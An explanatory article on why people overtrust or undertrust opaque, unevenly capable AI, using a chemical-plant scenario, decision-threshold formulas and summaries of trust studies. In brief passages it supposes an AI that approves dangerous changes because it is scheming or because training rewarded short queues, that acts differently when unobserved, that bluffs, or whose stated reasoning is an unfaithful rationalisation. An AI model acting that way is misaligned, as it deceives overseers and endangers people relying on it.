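# Relying on advanced AI whose reasoning is opaque, and misjudging what it can do safely

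## What it means to rely on an AI whose reasoning is opaque

People increasingly act on the work of AI systems without being able to follow how the systems produced it. Examples include computer code, readings of medical images and, since November 2026, a proof of one of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. A person relies on an AI when they act on its output, or let it act, without redoing the work. Engineers rely on calculators and patients rely on surgeons in the same way. Advanced AI combines two difficulties. Its reasoning is often opaque, meaning that the people relying on it cannot follow it well enough to tell whether it is sound. Its abilities are also jagged, meaning that it is strong on some hard tasks and weak on others that people find easy, so users often do not know which jobs it can do safely.

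Suppose a chemical plant gives an AI the job of approving or rejecting changes to its safety settings, such as the pressure at which a relief valve opens. The plant handles 10,000 requests a year, of which 9,500 (95%) are familiar and 500 (5%) are of a new kind, perhaps because the plant has started making a different product. Approving a dangerous change counts as an error, but rejecting a safe one does not, since it only causes delay. The operators do not know the AI's error rate on either kind of request, and they have to decide whether its approvals should take effect without an engineer reviewing each one.

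### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for this decision comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine properly. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who still have to work alongside it. A plant manager who installed the AI and left one operator to glance over 27 decisions a day between other duties would arguably be committing abuse in this sense.

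In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude of expecting an agent to help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine, since an operator may trust a controller and still have no time to switch it on. Their examples include both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefit.

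Overtrust means relying on an AI for a task more than its real chance of doing it safely warrants. Undertrust means refusing to rely on an AI when its real performance would warrant it. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", and they apply both "overtrust" and "distrust" to the attitude rather than to reliance. Recent work on AI, such as *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026), uses "undertrust" instead.

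People can rely too much or too little on a computer in much the same task. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was there. Some students saw a computer's verdict before they answered. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the computer was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and they tended to over-rely on it whether it was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. Other students answered first and saw the verdict afterwards, then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those given feedback that the computer had done far better, 81% chose their own. The two set-ups measured different choices, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that undertrust is worth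 guarding against as well as overtrust.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the AI performs the task in question. Lee and See add two properties that matter for an uneven system. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they feel about equally sure of a system that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function, or to conditions at a particular moment, instead of to the machine as a whole. If a plant operator has a single general opinion of "the AI", their trust has low specificity, and that opinion may fit the 9,500 familiar requests well but be badly wrong about the other 500.

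People do not reliably learn how much to trust an AI by using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI readings of skin lesions, and their trust did not move closer to the AI's actual performance as they went along. Disclosing the AI's limitations beforehand reliably affected only their judgements of single cases. Fifteen cases gave participants little experience, and they did not see the true diagnoses. But plant operators may be no better placed to learn, since a dangerous setting can go unnoticed until the valve has to open.

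### Three sources of opacity

Opacity makes a system harder to predict and control. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that using such a system may even be negligent if its users could foresee that its unpredictability might lead to danger. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguished three causes of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Publishing the code would end the secrecy and teaching would reduce the illiteracy, but a large AI system could still remain opaque.

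An AI's reasoning may be hidden in the computation of its neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Training automatically adjusts the network's numerical settings until the outputs are good, and no programmer writes down the rule it ends up applying. In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's account of "representational opacity", as explained in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the functions between layers are so complex that nobody can tell how the model represents the thing it makes predictions about. The features it uses may match no human concept. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), people classify animals by eyes or fur, while networks often use pixel patterns too subtle for people to see.

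The learning process that produces a network is also opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this opacity from that of the trained network's predictions, and attributes it to sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback and dependence on context, which also limit scientists' understanding of complex natural systems. So an engineer at the plant could see every number inside the AI and still not know whether it approved a valve change because of the physics or because the request form resembled earlier approved ones.

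Reasoning can also be opaque when all of it is visible, if it is too long or too advanced to follow. Humphreys' earlier notion of epistemic opacity, introduced for computer simulations, fits this case. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes it as a situation in which the steps that matter are more than a human can follow. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After several checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

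Alpöge released no paper in ordinary mathematical prose. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version is 60,000 pages long. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Relying on the theorem is still reasonable because software can confirm each step, but a request to change a valve setting comes with no such checker.

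Whether an AI's reasoning is too advanced to follow depends partly on who is reading it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that an algorithm can be opaque to some users and not to others. A thermodynamic argument that a process-safety engineer follows easily may be opaque to the shift operator who has to act on it.

Finally, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, which is easy to miss because the reader does get an explanation. A common way to explain a complex model is to fit a simple one, such as a small decision tree, to its outputs and present the simple model's logic. The two models can agree on the outputs but work quite differently inside. *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes explanations of AI as often closer to plausible rationalisations, shaped to fit what people expect a cause to look like, than to disclosures of how the system works. That paper is a study of AI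 politics that summarises technical research second-hand, but the decision tree example shows how an explanation can match a system's outputs without describing how it produced them.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text may reflect all or part of what produced the answer, or it may be a plausible justification that played no part in it, and it can read equally well in each case. The plant's AI might write two pages on relief-valve capacity when the deciding factor was a note marking the request as urgent. Ventura and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that explanations can raise people's trust without reliably improving their decisions. An operator deciding whether to rely on the AI may well be worse off with a convincing but false explanation than with none.

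### Being able to do the task, and behaving acceptably

Whether an AI can do a task safely depends on both its ability and its behaviour. At the plant, it must be able to tell a dangerous change from a safe one. It must also actually reject the changes it recognises as dangerous, and leave alone the settings nobody asked it to touch. An AI that knows too little chemistry could approve a dangerous change while following every instruction. Even if it knew chemistry very well, it could approve one because its training had rewarded short queues or, in the extreme case, because it was scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim.

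Research on trust between people makes a similar distinction. Lee and See draw on a review that reduced the grounds for trust to ability, integrity (keeping to principles the other person finds acceptable) and benevolence (having motives in line with that person's). For machines, they use performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Haritz and colleagues write that ability translates reasonably well into reliability, but that integrity and benevolence are awkward terms for software that is not an agent. That seems right for a classifier that scores skin lesions, but it is less persuasive for a system that plans its own steps and changes settings in a working plant. One can also ask whether such a system behaves acceptably without deciding whether it has motives.

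Evidence that an AI is able to do a task safely can leave open whether it will do so in practice. A test made up of hazardous valve changes would measure ability, but an AI that passed might still act differently when the queue was long and nobody was grading it.

Guessing is a small example of the difference between a model's ability and its conduct. A language model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question can say so or bluff with a plausible falsehood, and bluffing is a matter of conduct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes the persistence of bluffing largely to how developers grade their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and under such grading a model always does best by guessing, however unsure it is. The paper proposes stating in the instructions how confident the model must be before it answers.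 The right level of confidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### When relying is worth the risk

Say that a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and not relying gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance that the AI is right, relying is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero only when

p > L / (G + L).

When the loss from a mistake (L) equals the gain from a success (G), relying on the AI is worthwhile if it is right more than half the time. When L is 99 times G, the AI has to be right more than 99% of the time. Overtrust then means relying on the AI when its chance of being right is below the threshold, and undertrust means refusing to rely on it when that chance is above the threshold. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse and disuse in nearly the same way, as departures from what someone trying to maximise gains or minimise losses would do.

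Doctors have had this formula since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same expression with B in place of G and H in place of L. Kalai and colleagues turn it into a marking scheme. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. The penalty is 9 points when the required confidence is 90%, and 99 points when it is 99%.

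Training a model to follow such an instruction has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which the model failed to learn different behaviour for different targets, and presents a method that teaches it to adjust. Even a model that complied perfectly would be using its own estimate of p, so its operators would still need reason to trust that estimate.

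The threshold rises if L is far more than 99 times G, as it may be when the loss is an explosion and the gain is an hour of an engineer's time. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will do certain harmful things never or very rarely, for instance no more than once in a million demands. The formula gives that standard when the loss from a mistake is about a million times the gain from a success. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the decision-maker weight harms more heavily than benefits, which raises the threshold further.

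The assumption that not relying on the AI costs nothing rarely holds either. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that an aid's reliability can only be judged against a standard of performance, and at the plant the obvious standard is the engineer who would otherwise do the review. If the engineer is right with probability q and costs c per request, the AI is the better choice when p > q − c/(G + L). Saving labour therefore justifies very little extra risk when mistakes are expensive. If L is 99G and the engineer costs half of G, the AI can be up to half a percentage point less reliable than the engineer and still be the better choice.

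The operators also have to apply the test to each kind of request separately, because the AI could be right on more than 99% of all requests but on a much smaller share of the 500 new ones. They do not know p for either kind, so for a single decision they should use their average estimate of it in the formula. If they think it equally likely that the AI is right on 99.9% of the new requests and on 97% of them, the average is 98.45%. With L at 99G they should then refuse, even though there is a 50% chance that the AI is good enough. Better evidence about the same AI could reverse that decision.

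## Why people misjudge what an AI can do

The operators will usually estimate how often the AI is right by watching it handle some requests and generalising to others, as people do with a new colleague. They would expect someone who can work out a relief valve's capacity from first principles to notice that a form gives the pressure in the wrong units. This inference is usually sound for people, because those who can do the hard parts of a job can nearly always do the easy parts. With a jagged AI, it can lead the operators to overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do.

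### An uneven frontier

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in 2023. The frontier is the line between what an AI can and cannot do. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), tasks that seem about equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides of it, and professionals have no obvious sign of which side a task is on.

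Each new model changes what AI can do, but its abilities remain uneven. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash six questions about visual details in films. The models were often right, even though some of the films are little known, but all three failed to name the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user reading the six questions would have had little basis for guessing which one all three would get wrong.

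An average score is a poor guide to a system like this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) compares the range of possible tasks to a river and the AI's knowledge to pylons holding up a bridge. The AI is least reliable in the middle of a wide gap between pylons. Suppose the bridge is 100 metres long and has nine spans of 5 metres and one of 55. The average span is 10 metres, but more than half of the tasks arriving at random points will land in the 55-metre span. Because of this effect, which statisticians call the inspection paradox, users run into an AI's weak spots more often than its average would lead them to expect.

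A user who cannot tell where an AI is unreliable has to accept or refuse it as a whole. In the model, such a user does not adopt the AI, even as it improves, until it is good enough to use blindly. Knowing where it is reliable would make it useful sooner, though this knowledge is less valuable once the AI can be used blindly. At the plant, a mistake does much more harm than a success does good, so the AI would have to be very reliable before anyone could use it blindly, and knowing where it is unreliable would stay valuable for a long time.

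### Generalising from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these inferences. Paid participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

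For most random pairs of questions, people saw no connection and did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and asked mostly about those. Wrong answers seem to have been more likely than right ones to prompt a revision. BERT predicted a 46% chance that participants would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Some revisions were badly mistaken. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, a model from 2023, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

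Because people choose what to give an AI, a more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h is the share of the user's questions to that model that are question x. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. In use, the mix depends on what people believe about the model.

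Suppose two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user gives the weaker model only arithmetic. The user decides that the stronger one is good at mathematics in general and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The weaker model then gets every question right and the stronger one only two-thirds, although the weaker model does no better on any given question.

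Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect, using a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when people expect a model's right answers and doubt its wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, which corresponds to a required confidence of 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first with 0.392. This is weak evidence for the reversal because the gap is only about 0.01, it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the human beliefs came from BERT, a language model. The argument about the two mathematics models doesn't depend on this result, and it shows that the reversal is at least possible.

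Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. Someone who thinks this way treats ability as a single scale, and so takes success on a hard problem as strong evidence of ability and failure on an easy one as strong evidence of a lack of it. Designers of school tests make much the same assumption about pupils, for whom it works well.

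In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 was given 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% of them right, against 67% for the average adult, and it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. Then 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do on these problems, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups expected fewer right answers on problems that people find hard. The expected decline was about half as steep for ChatGPT as for a person, but ChatGPT's actual accuracy barely declined. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

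This way of thinking pushes people towards using an AI for everything or for nothing. In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether a person or the AI should attempt a problem, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. With ten problems of each kind, this yields 14.4 right answers on average, against 13.2 for giving the AI all of them. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal black box, 15% gave it every problem and 73% chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but many participants still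 had the wrong policy after 60 rounds of feedback.

The same habit can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were more like human misunderstandings than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install one is a more understandable mistake than an answer about baby food. Trust fell 75% further among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet most of Dewey's answers earn high ratings for usefulness, so a strange mistake was a poor reason to avoid it.

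Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so neither is a guide to what current systems get wrong. They are better evidence about how people reason, though people may have become better at judging AI as they have used it more.

### Consultants and a task outside the frontier

The best-known test of jaggedness at work is a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which circulated as a working paper in 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave some of the 758 participating Boston Consulting Group consultants no AI, some access to GPT-4, and some GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

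GPT-4 was good at one set of tasks, which involved inventing and launching a new product. According to Harvard Business School, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. The other task was a brand strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. On that task, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering. The two AI groups averaged about 19 percentage points below the group without AI.

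GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. The consultants tended to trust its analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. Most of them could evidently have solved the case unaided, so relying on the AI made their judgement worse. The group that received training did worst, which may be because an overview of how to write prompts makes people readier to use a tool without teaching them where it fails.

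A current model might well solve the brand case, so the 19-point loss is not a reliable estimate of how AI affects consultants today. The result is still relevant because the same people, using the same tool for the same kind of work, did much better on one task and much worse on another. A consultant who judged GPT-4 by the product-launch work would have had good reason to trust it with the brand strategy.

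### When an answer is already on the screen

People can misjudge which tasks to give an AI. They also have to decide whether to accept a particular answer, and seeing that answer can change their sense of whether they know enough to answer the question.

In five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, 3,132 people tried to answer the six film questions, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. The AI answered live in the first experiment, and participants in the others saw its stored answers. In Study 4, the advice appeared without participants asking for it. Some groups in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". The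 table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Study | Participants | Money at stake | No AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI advice were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The people with advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have kept some of them from giving correct answers they would otherwise have given. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, people with AI advice had an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

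Putting money at stake helped somewhat. In Study 2 it reduced the number of times people asked the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and raised the share of right answers among people with AI access from 10% to 17%. Studies 3 and 4 found similar gains in accuracy. But people with AI advice still rarely said "I don't know". On the Study 2 figures, they lost an average of about 6 cents a question, and would have lost nothing if they had declined every question.

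They may not have been foolish to answer. Gains and losses were equal, so answering made sense for anyone who thought the AI was right more than half the time, and people used to chatbots getting film questions right had little reason to suspect that these had been chosen to make one fail. It was still overtrust by the definition used here, because the AI's real chance of being right was far below one half. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually correct. If they do, the effect would often be harmless, but it would matter at the plant, where "I don't know" means calling an engineer and the operator most needs to call one about the requests that the AI gets wrong.

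More experience with an AI does not necessarily help people judge it better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not learn the correct answers, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%.

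The researchers treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive when there was no feedback, although the last two figures look counterintuitive. People relied on the chatbot heavily from the start and stopped only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. This may help explain why, in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, which also gave no feedback, experience did not improve people's trust.

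### Explanations and confidence figures

Explaining an AI's answer can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of support, starting with 27 people who solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel in a pattern. Participants got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% right once they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

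A larger experiment, with 100 participants in five groups, compared written explanations with confidence figures. The AI was wrong on four of every ten puzzles. When it was wrong, people who saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option.

The revised version of the paper reports that the differences in recovery between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), so this is not strong evidence for confidence figures. With 20 people in each group, a result this close to the threshold could easily come from either a real effect or chance. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups may not have seen the same wrong answers.

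The pattern changed when 80 other people worked on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's written explanations helped most, though people who saw them still recovered from fewer than half of its errors (47.5%, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only the answer). The people who saw explanations also accepted more of the AI's correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

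A plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can check a verbal account of a visual pattern. Other findings are consistent with this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. By contrast, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

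Explanations sometimes seem to make no difference. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported about the same confidence and reliance whether the AI explained its verdict, its uncertainty or nothing. When its advice was wrong, their average confidence was between 5.6 and 5.8 out of 7, only slightly lower than when it was right.

At the plant, a capacity calculation that an engineer can redo is likely to be more useful than two pages of general reasoning, even if the stated reasoning did produce the answer.

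### Evidence that people trust AI too little

Several experiments suggest the opposite. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether jaggedness itself puts people off in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

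People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not significant. This partly conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that failures on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust, although survey ratings of AI's usefulness did fall slightly more after failures on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with weaknesses unlike a human's if the pattern is clear to them. Nobody minds that calculators can't hold a conversation, because everyone knows they can't. The pattern in the diagram experiment was fairly easy to spot because all the failures were at one end of the difficulty range. In most real work, the pattern of an AI's strengths and weaknesses is probably harder to see.

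The bids also suggest that people respond too weakly to an AI's record. They fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Its value therefore fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6. By this measure, participants undervalued the tool by 18 cents after one failure and by 4 cents after five. The comparison is rough, because they had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they would do as well.

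*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of undertrust. It analyses an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants recorded their own answer first, then saw one from GPT-4o or from Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help, yet people gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that an ideally rational person would have. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while people using it were right 85.1% of the time. When GPT-4o's answer differed from their own, people took GPT-4o's 70% of the time, while a rule that picked the likelier answer would have taken it about 92% of the time.

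Kong and colleagues were also looking for an error that can make AI advice harmful even when people do not overrate the AI. If an engineer and an AI base their views on the same evidence, the AI's agreement adds little. Someone who treats it as independent confirmation counts the shared evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, a person who makes this mistake completely decides by the sign of

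ℓ_H + β ℓ_A,

where ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the strength of the human's and the AI's evidence, measured in log-odds, and β is trust, with 1 meaning full weight. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When λ is greater than 1 − β/2, a sufficiently weak AI makes the person less accurate than they would be alone.

Suppose an engineer has ten equally informative clues about a valve change and is right 84.1% of the time. An AI sees only five of those clues. If the engineer adds the AI's verdict at full weight, those five clues count twice, and the engineer's accuracy falls to 82.9%. The loss is small, but the verdict should have had no weight because it added no information. An engineer who distrusted the AI would lose less accuracy, so some distrust can protect people who overlook the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

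Little of this happened in the data. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and rejected the hypothesis that people ignored it completely. Even if people had ignored it completely, at the measured level of trust a weak AI could have done harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%. Most of what people lost with GPT-4o came from relying on it too little.

### When to expect each error

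The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they differ in whether people answered before they could see the AI's answer. Participants who underweighted GPT-4o had already committed to an answer, while people in the film experiments could see the AI's answer before giving their own. Dzindolet and colleagues' two soldier-spotting experiments differed in the same way. Confidence also matters. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when it disagreed.

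Answering first offers only partial protection, however. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also recorded their own answers before talking to the chatbot, and it still changed some of their minds. In the first two experiments, the final test used the question each person had been least sure of, which probably made them easier to persuade. Conversation also seems to increase persuasion, since talking with the chatbot changed people's minds substantially more often than a one-line statement of its answer did.

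The other reason is that people's reliance on AI varies less than the AI's reliability. Kong and colleagues found that people behaved nearly the same with GPT-4o as with the much weaker Llama, and the bids for the diagram tool changed much less than its record did. If people trust every AI to a similar, moderate degree, they will undertrust the strong ones and overtrust the weak ones. They can make both errors with a single jagged AI. Campaigns to raise or lower trust in general would then reduce one error but worsen the other. Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that weighed each answer by its likelihood of being right. It gained 2.6 points of accuracy with GPT-4o but did 1.4 points worse than the real participants with Llama, apparently because people could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

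At the plant, undertrust is most likely when the AI disagrees with a view that an experienced engineer has already formed about a familiar request. Overtrust is most likely on the 500 requests of a new kind, where the operator has no prior view, sees a fluent recommendation and may never learn whether it was right.

Expertise does not reliably protect against either error. The consultants were experienced professionals doing work close to their daily jobs, and those with GPT-4 did worse on the brand case. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which professional radiologists made the opposite error, and AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own. Experts may be especially prone to that second mistake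 because they are the people most likely to have already seen what the AI detected.

Skill affects how much people gain from AI. On the product-launch tasks, consultants in the lower half of the skill range improved by 31% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half by 11%. But people who know a subject may still not know where an AI fails in it, or judge their own skill correctly. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. Experts' main advantage is that they can work out the answer independently and compare it with the AI's. They lose that advantage if they read the AI's answer first and stop there, and it may fade over the years if they leave most of the work to the AI.

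## How a misjudged task turns into harm

Suppose the plant's manager watches the AI handle familiar requests for a month, finds no mistakes, and lets it approve requests of every kind. The plant then starts making a product that gives off gas when it overheats. Someone asks to raise the pressure at which a relief valve opens, and the AI approves the change using calculations that suit the old product. Its recommendation has the same layout and tone as hundreds of sound ones, so the operator only glances at it before passing it on, and a technician resets the valve. The error has no effect until a batch overheats some months later.

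The accident needs all of these steps. The manager has to misjudge the task, the AI has to err, the error has to look like good work, the operator has to miss it, and the technician has to act on it. Over many uses,

expected harm = N × e × m × C,

where N is the number of uses, e is the AI's error rate, m is the share of errors that review misses, and C is the average cost of an error that gets through. Overtrust can raise three of these at once. People who think too highly of an AI use it more often, give it tasks on which it errs more, and check its work less carefully.

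### Where the plant's errors come from

Suppose the AI wrongly approves a dangerous change in 0.1% of familiar requests and 10% of new ones, and that review catches half of its errors.

| Kind of request | Requests a year | Error rate | Errors | Errors that review misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| New | 500 | 10% | 50 | 25 |
| All | 10,000 | about 0.6% | 59.5 | 29.75 |

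The plant can expect about 60 errors a year, about 30 of which get through. About 84% of the errors come from the 5% of requests that are new, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. When a mistake loses 99 times what a success gains, the AI needs to be right at least 99% of the time. It is right 99.4% of the time overall, but only 90% of the time on new requests, which is far too low.

The plant would prevent more errors by sending new requests to an engineer than by improving the AI on familiar ones. Making the AI perfect on familiar requests would remove fewer than 10 of the 60 errors. Sending the new requests to an engineer, at about two per working day, would remove 50 errors and add five a year if the engineer were wrong 1% of the time. This only works if someone notices that a request is new, and a request about the new product may arrive on the same form as all the others.

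A better AI can lead to more harm, because people may respond to the improvement by checking its work less carefully and using it more. Suppose an upgrade halves both error rates, but the operators relax and review catches only a quarter of the errors instead of half. About 22 errors then get through, down from 30. If the company also responds by giving the AI twice as many requests in the same proportions, about 45 get through. The extra use brings extra benefits, so it isn't necessarily a mistake, but a lower error rate alone does not show that the plant has become safer.

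### How much review misses

Review may catch fewer than half of the errors. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

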